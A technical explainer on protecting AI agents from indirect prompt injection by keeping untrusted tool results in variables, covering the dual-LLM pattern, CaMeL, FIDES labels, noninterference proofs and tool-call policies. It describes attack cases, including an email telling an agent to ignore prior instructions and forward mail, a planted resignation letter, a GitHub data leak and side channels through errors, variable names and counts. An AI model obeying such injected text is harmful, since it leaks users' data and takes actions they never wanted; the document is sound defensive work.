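# Keeping untrusted tool results out of an LLM planner's context: variables versus a shared conversation history

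## How tool results enter an agent's conversation, and why that is a risk

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as tools that search a mailbox, read a file or send a message. The agent's planner is the language model that reads the user's request and chooses which tools to call. Most agents add whatever a tool returns (the tool result) to the same running text as the user's request, and the planner reads all of it before choosing the next step. Anyone who can place text where a tool will fetch it, for instance by emailing the user, can therefore try to redirect the agent by planting instructions in that text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

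In some designs, ordinary software stores each tool result in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name. These designs differ from those that use a shared conversation history in the attacks they stop, the tasks they can complete and what they cost to run. These differences all start with how a tool result normally reaches the planner.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the developer specifies which operations are available, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers) runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange. The application sends a prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs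 the code, and then makes a second request containing the original prompt, the call, and the output.

An agent repeats this exchange until the model produces a final answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, calls this cycle the agent loop. At each pass the software gives the planner the conversation history, a list of messages that each have a role. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, a user message holds the request, an assistant message holds the model's output (either a tool call or an answer), and a tool message holds whatever the tool returned. The software then joins the whole list into one string of text. Role names differ between providers. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a message type named UserMessage carries both tool results and the user's own input to the model.

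In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email from an attacker contains an instruction to ignore everything before it and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The table lists the conversation history before and after the agent reads the mailbox.

| Stage | Role | Contents of the message | Who supplied the contents |
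|---|---|---|---|
| Before the read | system | Standing instructions for the agent | The developer |
| Before the read | user | The request about Project X | The user |
| Before the read | assistant | A call to the tool that reads emails | The planner |
| After the read | tool | The text of the emails, the attacker's instruction among them | The user's correspondents and the attacker |

The planner should next output a call to the email-sending tool with the manager's address and a summary. If the injection works, it instead outputs a call to the same tool with the attacker's address and the top email in the mailbox. Both calls have the correct form, and the user's task requires the sending tool, so software that checks only whether a call is valid will run either one.

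### Why the planner cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection looks like a similar problem, and programmers have solved it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of a query. Parameterized queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the attacker's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no way to separate instructions from data like this. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and that computation does not distinguish between the two. In his example, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV ordering a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it for interview, and the model receives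 that sentence in the same form as the recruiter's own instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent such attacks as completely as parameterized queries prevent SQL injection.

Message roles are supposed to supply the missing boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool role as marking outside content that the model should use but never obey, and tests how far models respect that marking. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to infer, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigned to each token. They then enclosed a short conversation about gardening entirely in user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, style outweighed the tag, and passages from the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average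 probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%. Attacks also succeeded more often where the measured confusion was higher. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached) rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Agents do not obey every stray command. In another of their experiments, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarize a web page containing a fake user command to upload that file. The attack succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models, but in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Susceptibility also varied when the security company Zscaler ran its own agent on 26 models against a web page that attackers had built to extract a payment. Four of them paid, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.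 But Ye and colleagues suspect that much of the resistance comes from familiarity with known attacks, which would explain why human testers who adapt their wording still succeed against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Researchers disagree about whether the weakness is permanent. The 2026 preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out very low attack success rates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and does not assume that a solution exists. Neither position gives someone building an agent today a boundary to rely on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey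 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings worth having, but not a hard security boundary. Filters and special training make a successful attack less likely but still possible.

### How one result affects every later step

The loop makes matters worse, because the history only grows. Write *h*₀ for the system and user messages, *c*₁ for the first tool call and *r*₁ for its result. After *k* calls the history is

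*h*ₖ = *h*₀, *c*₁, *r*₁, …, *c*ₖ, *r*ₖ

and the planner's next output is *M*(*h*ₖ), where *M* is the model, with the list of available tools held fixed. If an attacker wrote part of *r*₁, that text is an input to the second call, the third call and every call after that. Developers can see this in the way they use the models. Anthropic's interface is stateless, so the application sends the full history with each request. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server keep the conversation between requests, which saves sending the old messages again but leaves them in the conversation.

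A conversation history that contains untrusted data, meaning data that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered, is a tainted context. Costa and colleagues cautiously treat everything the model produces from such a history as possibly influenced by the untrusted data, since nobody can trace exactly which input words led to which output words. Later trusted messages do not remove the taint. Suppose the agent ignores the planted email and sends the summary correctly, and the user then asks it to tidy up the Project X folder. The attacker's text is still in the history when the planner chooses which files to delete. Taint indicates only possible influence, so a harmless newsletter taints the history just as an attack does.

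An injection can change an agent's control flow, that is, which tools it calls, in what order and under what conditions. In the Project X task, the control flow is reading the emails and then sending one message.

Data flow is which values reach which tool arguments and where those values came from. In the same task, text from the emails should flow into the message body, while the recipient's address should come from the user's request or a trusted address book.

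So the task requires untrusted data to influence the body, but not the recipient or the choice of tool. With a shared history, however, the planner produces all three in response to a single query that includes the attacker's text.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what a defense trusts and what it assumes an attacker can do. The usual threat model for these designs, which Costa and colleagues describe, trusts the user's messages, the developer's system message, the language model and the tools as the developer has set them up. It assumes the attacker cannot alter any of these, but can tamper with some of the data that tools fetch and observe the effects of some tool calls, for example by receiving an email or watching a website's traffic.

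Trusting the model means assuming only that nobody has sabotaged it. The model can still misread a legitimate request and do damage without any attacker involved, and keeping untrusted data out of its context does not prevent that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that some threat models also cover poisoned training data and poisoned document databases. Trusting user messages also carries a risk, because an attacker may persuade the user to paste hostile text into the request.

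Trustworthiness and secrecy are separate properties of data. A search of a company database may return confidential data that only trusted staff can write, while a web search returns public data that anyone could have written. A mailbox raises both concerns because its contents are private and anyone who knows the address can add to them.

### Unwanted actions and leaked data

The first kind of harm is an action that the user did not want. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's browser agent that its automated attack-finding system discovered. The system placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction in it and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. Payments,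 deletions and password changes are also consequential tool calls.

The second kind is a leak. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, an email induces the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. An agent can also leak data without a tool for sending it. If the agent's answer includes an image whose web address has private data encoded in it, displaying the answer sends that data to whoever runs the site.

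The Project X attack does both kinds of harm, which is common. Wang and colleagues classed 30 of 37 attack papers as aiming to corrupt what the system does and only four as aiming at confidentiality, but they observed that leaks increasingly depend on hijacked actions. A defense against one harm does not necessarily prevent the other. Restricting confidential text to authorized readers does not stop the agent from deleting a folder, and a legitimate message can still carry a secret to someone who should not have it even if only the user's request may determine which tools run.

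It is hard to say how often criminals attempt any of this. Google searched a large archive of public web pages for known injection patterns and found mostly pranks, attempts to win favorable treatment from AI assistants, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. The malicious cases were few and crude, though their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search did not cover email or most social media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported a live email campaign in October 2026. The security company Barracuda analyzed that campaign but did not say how widespread it was.

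### The proposal to separate reading from acting

One response is to let the agent read anything and then restrict what it may do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. With a shared history, this rule is safe but very restrictive. Once the planner has read a stranger's email, it may do only what a stranger could ask for, which excludes sending mail from the user's account, so the Project X task stops halfway.

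Willison (2023) had proposed a way around this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, published on 25 April 2023. In his view, system prompts, escaped delimiters and AI-based attack detectors had all failed, and users who must approve every action soon learn to click "OK" without looking. He therefore asked what part of a useful assistant could be built safely if injection remained unsolved, and proposed that the model with tools should never read untrusted text. A second, quarantined model would read it and have no tools, and a controller, which is ordinary software, would store the text and give the first model only variable names. Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes the software much more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the model with tools defeats the protection. It also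 doesn't stop an attacker from using the quarantined model's output to persuade the user to copy private data onto a hostile website. Two years later he added a note that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, had identified a potential flaw in the proposal and addressed it.

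## Keeping tool results in variables, step by step

Willison's proposal depends on what the controller does between tool calls. Costa and colleagues write this out as an algorithm alongside the one for an ordinary agent, and the two differ in only a few lines.

### Two ways to handle a tool result

Costa and colleagues call the two procedures the basic planner and the variable-passing planner, although most of each is controller code around the language model that does the planning. The controller runs the procedure once for every new message *m*, which may be the user's request, a tool result or the model's own output. In simplified form, the basic planner is:

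```
history = history + m
if m is the user's request or a tool result:
    query the model with history
if m is a tool call f(args):
    run f(args)
if m is an answer:
    finish
```

The variable-passing planner handles tool results and tool calls differently:

```
if m is a tool result with value v:
    x = FRESH()                     (make a new name)
    memory[x] = v                   (store the value)
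    history = history + x           (append only the name)
    query the model with history
if m is a tool call f(args):
    history = history + m
    run f(EXPAND(memory, args))     (replace names by values)
```

The controller appends the call to the history with the variable name still in place, because appending the expanded call would put the stored text in the history. EXPAND also makes only one pass over the arguments, so it does not expand names inside stored text. If the controller kept substituting until no names were left, an email containing another variable's name could pull that variable's value into an outgoing message.

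The model has to use the variable names correctly. Constrained decoding, which limits each token to those that fit a permitted form, can guarantee that the model outputs only names that exist and keeps them separate from literal text. Costa and colleagues also wrote a system message telling the model to copy names exactly, never invent one, and stop if it cannot continue without inspecting the data. They tuned their system messages by hand for GPT-4o, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reuses the message for their full system.

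### Sending three emails to a colleague

Suppose the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and send them to a colleague, Priya. Costa and colleagues use nearly the same task. Both procedures make the same two tool calls. The table lists everything the controller adds to the planner's input before each query, and what the planner outputs.

| Query | Added to the input by the basic procedure | Added to the input by the variable-passing procedure | Planner's output |
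|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system message and the user's request | The same | In both: `read_emails(number=3)` |
| 2 | That call and the full text of the three emails | That call and the name `#read_emails_0` | Basic: `send_message` to Priya, with the emails copied out in full. Variable-passing: `send_message(to="Priya", message=#read_emails_0)` |
| 3 | The second call, emails included, and the sending tool's confirmation | The second call, with the name unexpanded, and the name `#send_message_0` | In both: a final answer |

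At the second query, the basic planner chooses a tool and a recipient based on an input that includes whatever the three senders wrote. The variable-passing planner makes the same choices based only on the system message, the request, its own first call and one variable name. If no attack succeeds, Priya receives the same text from either planner, including any instruction that an attacker planted in it. At the third query, the algorithm hides even the confirmation, so the planner's input shows that the sending tool returned something but not whether the message went out.

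### Summarizing an email that the planner never reads

Summarizing an email, unlike forwarding one, requires understanding it, so Willison's worked example adds the quarantined model. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the system handles the request in the following steps.

1. The controller passes the request to the planner. The planner outputs a call to fetch one email and assign it to `$VAR1`.
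2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
3. The planner outputs a call to the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1". The controller puts the email's text in place of the name and runs the quarantined model on the result.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summarization has completed.
5. The planner outputs a reply to the user that contains the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary as it displays the reply.

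At every step, the planner's input contains only the request, its own outputs and the controller's notices. An instruction in the email to delete the mailbox may well take over the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text, which the controller stores as `$VAR2`. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the store as a memory that the planner can manipulate only by reference.

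The controller runs the tools, calls both models, stores the values and controls the screen, and it must keep the two models' inputs separate at every step. The notice in step 4 is safe because its wording is fixed. If the controller added the summary's first line to the notice, the email's author could influence the planner's input.

### Why hidden text cannot steer the planner

Take two runs of the three-email task. The system message, the request and the tools are identical, but the emails are harmless in one run and contain an injection in the other. As before, *h*₀ is the planner's first input and *c*ₖ its *k*th output, but *M*(*c* | *h*) is now the probability that the model outputs *c* when its input is *h*. The controller answers each call *c*ₖ with a name *x*ₖ that depends only on what is already in the history, such as the tool's name and a running count. After *k* calls the history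 is

*h*ₖ = *h*₀, *c*₁, *x*₁, …, *c*ₖ, *x*ₖ

Both runs start from the same *h*₀. Now suppose that after *k* calls each possible history is equally likely in the two runs. From any given history *h*, both runs draw the next output from the same distribution, *M*(· | *h*), and the controller then appends the same name. So each possible history after *k* + 1 calls is equally likely in the two runs as well, and by induction this holds at every step. The probability of a whole sequence of outputs is

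*P*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) = *M*(*c*₁ | *h*₀) · *M*(*c*₂ | *h*₁) · … · *M*(*c*ₙ | *h*ₙ₋₁)

and the emails appear in none of these factors. With the basic planner, *h*₁ contains the text of the emails, so the two runs can diverge from the second output onwards.

The argument would hold even for a model that obeyed every instruction it read, injected or not. It covers which tools the planner calls, their order, and the arguments as the planner wrote them. The values of the variables named in those arguments still differ between the runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the same limit in CaMeL, where an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a variable's value but cannot pass instructions to the planner.

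Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines it for secrets, requiring that any two runs that differ only in their secret inputs look the same to an observer. The argument above replaces the secrets with untrusted text and the observer's view with the planner's choices. Dongol considers the property too strong for a useful agent, since an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests is supposed to reveal when the user is free. The version for untrusted text is also restrictive, because a planner whose calls cannot depend on the emails cannot decide whether to create a calendar event based on whether one of them asks for a meeting. Without some form of inspection (revealing a variable's content to the planner), it can complete only data-independent tasks, which the same fixed sequence of tool calls solves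 whatever the data contains.

Two groups have proved related results and checked the proofs by computer. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with long-term memory whose planner sees only opaque names for untrusted content until someone confirms it. Its theorem compares two runs with the same starting point, user input and random draws, but arbitrarily different untrusted content. If the contents of the confirmation screen and the decisions made there are the same in both runs, the planner's operations, tool calls and replies are identical. An attacker can therefore influence the planner only through something that also appears on that screen. The theorem holds only if the software labels data correctly by source, leaves stored content unaltered and displays it faithfully.

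Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove noninterference for every program in a small language for writing agents, including agents that generate and run code. Their theorem also covers runs that don't finish, which the simple induction leaves out because it assumes that each call returns. If a hidden value makes a tool hang or makes the software block the run, the planner receives no further input, so the two runs can differ in whether they finish. They show that the distance between the two distributions of results (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 4% of runs fail to finish with one set of emails and 10% with the other, the distance is at most 0.07. For programs that always finish, it is zero.

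### Comparing the planner's inputs byte for byte

These proofs don't cover text that reaches the planner by a route outside their model of the system. In practice, the guarantee holds only if the planner's first input is the same whatever the hidden content, and nothing the controller adds later depends on that content. *AgentSecBench* (2026) calls a condition of this kind "model-visible channel closure".

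To test both conditions, a developer first records a run, saving every request the controller sends to the planner and every output it gets back. The developer then replaces the hidden content, runs the controller again with the recorded outputs in place of the live model, and compares the two sets of requests byte for byte. Replaying the outputs removes the model's randomness, but clocks, random identifiers and the order of items in a list can still cause harmless differences, so the test has to hold those constant too. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that changing only the hash seed, an arbitrary number that Python programs use internally, can change the outcome of a security test.

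A tester could instead examine behavior, as AgentSecBench does, by holding the trusted instruction fixed, changing the untrusted data and checking whether a protected property of the response or action changes. With a live model, this takes many runs because identical inputs can produce different outputs. It can also miss a leak, since a model may ignore leaked text during the test and follow a better-worded attack later. The byte comparison finds the leak whether or not the model acts on it, but only if the replacement content triggers the leak, so the tester has to choose replacements with particular leaks in mind.

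### How hidden content gets back to the planner

Error messages can carry untrusted text back to the planner. Suppose the planner passes a variable holding text from an email to a calendar tool as the date, and the text is not a date. Many tools would return an error that quotes the value. If the controller forwards that error, the planner reads text written by the email's author. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) models a tool run as producing an output stream, an error stream, an exit code and a running time. A controller that hides only the output stream leaves the other three exposed.

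CaMeL has a weakness of this kind, according to Garby and colleagues. Its planner writes a program, and if the program fails, a retry loop outside the system's data tracking calls the planner again. The loop censors the error messages, but without a formal guarantee. Even an error with no text reveals that the attempt failed, which is one bit. Because the loop can repeat, an adaptive program can make each attempt succeed or fail according to a different bit of a secret, so about 20 attempts would be enough to reveal a six-digit code.

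The simplest remedy is not to retry. In *CapLite* (2026), the planner commits to its calls before any tool returns a result, and the first tool error stops all remaining calls that write data. That presumably leaves some tasks half finished. Garby and colleagues' agent tests its program on artificial data, fixes it there and only then runs it on the real data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a proposal from the vendor SentinelAI, suggests replacing exceptions with a uniform result that has an "ok" field and an "error" field. This helps only if the planner never sees the "error" field, and even then the "ok" field reveals one bit.

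A tester can check for these leaks by filling the hidden fields with malformed values, each containing a distinctive marker, and searching the planner's input for the markers. Comparing that input with the input from a successful run then reveals the remaining bit.

**Variable names.** Costa and colleagues build each name from the tool's name, a count, a position in the list and the field's name, so that the model can more easily tell where a value came from and what type it is. A field name such as "subject" is safe because the tool's developer chose it. But some tools use data as field names. In one of their published traces, a tool returned hotel reviews under each hotel's name, and the planner saw a variable called `#get_rating_reviews_for_hotels-result-0.Le Marais Boutique#`. This did no harm, because the user had typed the hotel's name in the request. A search for all hotels in a city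 would put names chosen by the hotels into the planner's input.

A length limit may not be enough protection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same title, Willison (2025) doubts that even 30-character names taken from untrusted documentation are safe. He points out that an attacker could call a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, and a coding agent might act on the name and delete files. The controller can avoid the problem by building names only from counters and a list of field names that the developer wrote. A test will miss this leak if its replacement data changes only the values and not the field names.

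The variable-passing algorithm stores a whole tool result in one variable. The version that Costa and colleagues tested stores each untrusted field in its own variable, so the planner can see how many records came back. In another of their traces, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The channel names and message text are all in variables. The planner requests each channel's messages in turn, receives an empty list for the fourth, and adds Alice to that channel. Its choice depends on the message count, which anyone who can post messages can change.

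An attacker gains less from this than from an ordinary injection, because the count affects only which existing channel the planner picks. But the planner's choice still depends on hidden content, contrary to the guarantee. Fields that a design leaves visible have a similar effect. In a banking task, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing the payment descriptions, and it guessed correctly because only one payment fell on January 1.

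Benchmarks of known attacks are unlikely to find leaks of this kind. Costa and colleagues tested both procedures on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and none against the variable-passing planner, even without further checks on its tool calls. Those attacks were written instructions for a model to read, and none worked by changing the number of messages. A tester can find the leak by replacing a list with a longer one, a shorter one and an empty one. Storing the whole list in a single variable prevents the leak, but then the planner can no longer complete the Slack task by counting.

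Untrusted text can also reach the planner after the first answer. In the last step of Willison's example, the summary appears on the user's screen. If the user then asks a follow-up question, the controller has to give the planner the version of the reply that contains `$VAR2`. If the program instead saves the conversation as displayed and reloads it for the next request, the summary of an attacker's email enters the planner's context. Activity logs can also bring the text back into context, as can the summaries that some agents make of a long conversation to save space. Long-term memory can carry the text into a later session. A byte comparison that stops at the first answer misses all of these cases, so the test needs a second request, a conversation long enough for the software to condense it, and a new session that starts from the saved state.

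**Developer mistakes.** A colleague may add a tool without storing its results in variables, leave on a debugging option that prints values into the history, or pass a short answer from the quarantined model directly to the planner because it looks harmless. Willison's rule is that nothing from the quarantined model goes back to the planner, even through other models, unless ordinary software has verified it, for example by checking it against a fixed set of categories. The controller can enforce this rule if a single function assembles every request to the planner and accepts only the developer's fixed text, the user's messages, the planner's own outputs and variable names. A new tool's results then stay hidden from the planner by default. An automatic byte comparison for every tool, run each time the code changes, would catch mistakes that get past that function.

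## Deciding which data to hide and which tool calls to allow

Putting every tool result in a variable hides much from the planner that no attacker could have written, such as the confirmation that a message was sent. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built on the variable-passing planner, uses information-flow control to hide less. Its controller labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it, then uses the labels to decide what the planner sees and which of its tool calls to run.

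### How labels combine

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if every source is trusted, so a summary of nine internal memos and one email from a stranger is untrusted.

A confidentiality label can be equally simple, public or secret, but a set of permitted readers is more useful. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only people who may read both documents may read text derived from both:

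{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The text could contain something from the second document, which A is not allowed to read, or from the first, which D is not allowed to read. Nobody can reliably trace a model's output to particular inputs, so the controller restricts the readers even when the text draws on only one document.

Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* describes how data could leak without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails, including one from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures and one from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorized to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, whatever it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it must ask before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without asking. The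 rule is blunt, since the agent must ask even if its reply to Marco doesn't mention sales.

Integrity labels can also be sets that list everyone who could have written the data. These sets grow when data is combined. If A, B and C can write to one file and B, C and D to another, any of the four could have contributed to the combined text. Someone who trusts everyone but D then has to treat all of the combined text as untrusted.

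The join, written ⊔, combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A full label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and the controller joins each part separately. Combining an untrusted, public web page with a trusted, confidential internal report therefore produces data that is both untrusted and confidential.

### One label for the whole conversation

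The simplest way to use labels is to leave the shared conversation history as it is and keep one label for all of it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls this design Basic-IFC. The system message and the user's request normally start out trusted and public. If *L* gives the label of a message or a history, then after *k* tool calls the label of the history is

*L*(*h*ₖ) = *L*(*h*₀) ⊔ *L*(*r*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*r*ₖ)

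The planner's outputs don't appear in the formula because each takes the label of the history it was generated from. A tool result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read. Joining never makes a label less restrictive, so the history's label either stays the same or becomes more restrictive.

In the earlier Project X task, where the agent summarizes emails for the user's manager, the history is trusted until the agent reads the mailbox. After that, the history and every part of the next call are untrusted, including the manager's address, even though the planner copied it from a trusted source. A controller that requires a trusted history for consequential actions then blocks the agent from sending the summary or taking any later consequential action, even if every email is harmless. To make the history trusted again, the developer would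 have to remove the emails and everything the planner wrote after reading them.

In this design an injection can still take over the planner. The only protection is the controller's refusal to run the resulting calls, and a narrower policy can refuse fewer of them. Microsoft describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss it in "issues". The attacker opens an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private data and posts it as a public comment. With labels, the history becomes untrusted when the agent reads the issue and also private when it fetches the data, and a policy forbids posting publicly from a history with both labels. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private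 ones, never has both labels in its history and can finish its work without interruption.

Costa and colleagues mention a less cautious way to label the planner's outputs, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues. It looks for the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, which can give it a less restrictive label. FIDES instead keeps untrusted data out of the history.

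### Hiding only what would raise the label

When a tool returns a result, the FIDES controller works through it from the outside in:

```
HIDE(v):
    if adding v would raise the history's label:
        store v with its label, and return a variable name
    if v is a list or a record:
        apply HIDE to each part of v
    otherwise:
        return v unchanged
```

In one example, the user's own mail server supplies an email's date, while the sender writes its subject and body. The conversation history is trusted so far.

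| Field | Integrity label | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| date | trusted | 5 October 2026, 09:14 |
| subject | untrusted | `#read_emails_0.subject` |
| body | untrusted | `#read_emails_0.body` |

The history is still trusted afterwards. Suppose the user wants the email forwarded to Priya only if it arrived today. A planner that saw only `#read_emails_0` couldn't decide, but this one can check the date and then pass the other two fields by name. The sender has a little influence over the decision by choosing when to write, but can't put an instruction in a timestamp.

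A label on a list or record also applies to everything inside it, so the developer can choose how much structure to reveal. If only the fields of each email are labeled untrusted, the planner can still count the emails. Labeling the whole list untrusted turns it into a single variable, which also hides the count and prevents the leak in the earlier Slack task.

The test in the first line depends on the history's current label. If the planner inspects an untrusted variable and the history becomes untrusted, adding more untrusted data no longer raises the history's integrity label, so the controller shows later untrusted results in full.

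The same test applied to confidentiality would hide almost everything in a mailbox, including the date, because the history starts out public and email is private. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues created variables only when the integrity label would rise. The planner could still see confidential but trusted data, and the controller protected it by checking where each tool call would send it.

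### Two rules for tool calls

Before running a tool call, the controller checks the call's labels against the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules, which the 2026 paper calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

- Trusted action: a consequential action may run only if the planner chose it in a trusted context.
- Permitted flow: a call may send data only to recipients who are all entitled to read it.

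In its strictest form, the trusted action rule also requires every argument to be trusted, which would prevent the agent from forwarding a stranger's email even if the user asked it to. FIDES can be more selective because a variable's value keeps its own label when the controller substitutes it for the variable's name, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument. A policy for `send_message` can then require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. The table applies that policy to a request to forward an email to Priya.

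| Situation | Recipient | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared history: the planner has read the email and writes out the whole call | "Priya", untrusted | Copied text, untrusted | Refused |
| FIDES: the planner takes the recipient from the request | "Priya", trusted | `#read_emails_0.body`, untrusted | Runs |
| FIDES: the quarantined model extracts the recipient from the email | `#query_llm_0`, untrusted | `#read_emails_0.body`, untrusted | Refused |

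In the last row, the planner never reads the email and chooses the tool in a trusted context, but the email's author could still choose the address. The policies from Costa and colleagues' experiments would allow this call because they checked the integrity of the call but not of its arguments. Anyone who copies those policies should add a check on the recipient.

Permitted flow limits what an injection can achieve but does not stop it. An attacker who controls the planner can still make it send messages, but only to people who were already entitled to the contents. Trusted action on its own lets confidential data go to someone new if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. An attacker therefore can't cause the data to reach new readers, a property called robust declassification.

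For the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues assigned the rules tool by tool. Deletions, payments, reservations and password changes require a trusted context. Sending an email or a chat message requires either a trusted context or recipients who may read the contents. The agent can therefore forward a private email to a new person at the user's request if its context is trusted, and it can still write to people who may read the contents if it isn't. Adding participants to a calendar event requires both conditions.

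Under the either-or policy for messages, an injection that controls the planner can still post text of the attacker's choosing in a Slack channel, as long as every member is entitled to read it. Costa and colleagues treat this as permitted behavior, but they block messages that contain links from untrusted data unless the context is trusted, to prevent leaks through web addresses.

Microsoft has written a similar policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel is permitted to read it. Otherwise, the user sees who would gain access and decides whether to send it. Because the policy doesn't check the readers when the context is trusted, it could miss the leak to Marco. If the organization labeled emails between colleagues as trusted, the agent could mistakenly send him the sales figures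 and the controller would allow it. Catching mistakes as well as attacks requires enforcing both rules.

Neither rule covers what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent books a meeting room only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the booking reveals that the file mentions one, even though the booking contains no text from the file. Preventing this would require blocking nearly every externally visible call after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

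### Who assigns the labels

The rules are only as reliable as the labels, which the language model does not assign. Costa and colleagues wrap each tool in a small function that labels the data the tool returns. They treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they acknowledge that someone may have since shared it more widely. A sender's address can count as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it.

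For the integrity labels in their experiments, though, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This gives a clean baseline for comparing designs, but the labels match the attacks exactly. Developers have no list of future attacks, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well people label real data.

In practice, labels tend to follow distinctions that software can already detect. In the 2026 paper's tests of agents on simulated Reddit and GitLab websites, posts and issue descriptions counted as untrusted because users write them, while the sites' own buttons and text boxes counted as trusted. GitHub, working with Microsoft, now offers optional labels on the data it supplies to agents. Files and issues from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labeled private and trusted. This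 is easy to apply, but it means trusting everyone who can write to a private repository and anything they paste into it.

Files with several authors are harder to label, because a plain text file rarely records who wrote which sentence. The cautious choice is to base the whole file's label on everyone who could have edited it, so a report is untrusted if one outside contractor can edit it. If the tool returns each comment or section as a separate field with its author, the controller can label each field and hide only those the contractor wrote.

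Many tools supply no labels. Often they connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's provider declare whether the tool only reads data, whether it reaches the outside world and whether it can destroy anything. Microsoft suggests deriving labels from these declarations. Results from tools that reach the outside world would be untrusted, results from tools that require a login would be private, and the controller would assume that anything in a call's arguments may reappear in its result. For finer labels, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and existing tools. The developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it and choose a policy, which is a lot of work for an agent with 50 tools.

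A system could also relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues allow this but warn that it can weaken the guarantee, because if the detector misses an attack, the system will label the attacker's text as trusted.

### Labeling too much or too little

Labeling too much data as untrusted makes some tasks fail. In one Slack task, the planner fetched the list of channels although the request already named the one it needed. The list was untrusted, so fetching it lowered the integrity of the context. In another task, the user wanted a password-reset link from the mailbox. The planner could not find the right one because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Authenticated sender addresses might have helped if the planner had been allowed to see them.

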